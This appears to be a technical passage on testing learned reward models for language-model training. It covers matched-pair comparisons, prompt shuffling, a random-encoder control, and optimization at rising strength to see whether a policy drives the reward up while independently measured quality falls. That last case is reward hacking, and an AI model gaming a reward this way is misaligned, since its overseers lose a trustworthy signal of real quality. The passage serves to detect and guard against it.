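The developer should compare the rewards for right and wrong answers, matched so that neither the prompt nor the answer alone reveals which pairing is right. Over 400 independent comparisons, a useless reward scores the right answer higher about 50% of the time, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a result below 55% counts against the reward. The developer should also rephrase the right answers. If rephrasing changes the reward more than an error does, that also counts against it.

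A **prompt-shuffling test** rescores each response with a different prompt on the same topic or, for a similarity reward, with that prompt's reference. The scores should fall clearly. If they hardly move, the reward is measuring how good a response looks in general, as Xu, Dong and colleagues found when they deleted the problem statement. Prompts on unrelated topics would make the test too easy, because a latent that holds only the topic would pass.

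**An untrained encoder can serve as a control.** The control uses an encoder of the same design with random weights and a new scoring head trained on the same preference data, and it goes through the same matched-pair test. If it does as well as the trained encoder, the head and the architecture explain the result, not the latent's training. Everything below the head has to stay frozen in both versions. In SARM's comparison the lower layers could adapt, which may have made the random encoder look better than it otherwise would have.

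**Optimization at increasing strength.** A reward that passes these tests can still fail once a policy changes what it writes. Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to begin. With n at 4, 16, 64 and 256, the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. Reinforcement learning with progressively weaker KL penalties can then optimize the reward more strongly. At each strength, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's encoder or training data, such as checked answers or ratings by people who can't see the reward. The reward fails if it keeps rising while this measure falls, and it's of little use if the measure never rises. The same runs can test an alarm based on the latent. The alarm fails if it doesn't go off while quality drops.
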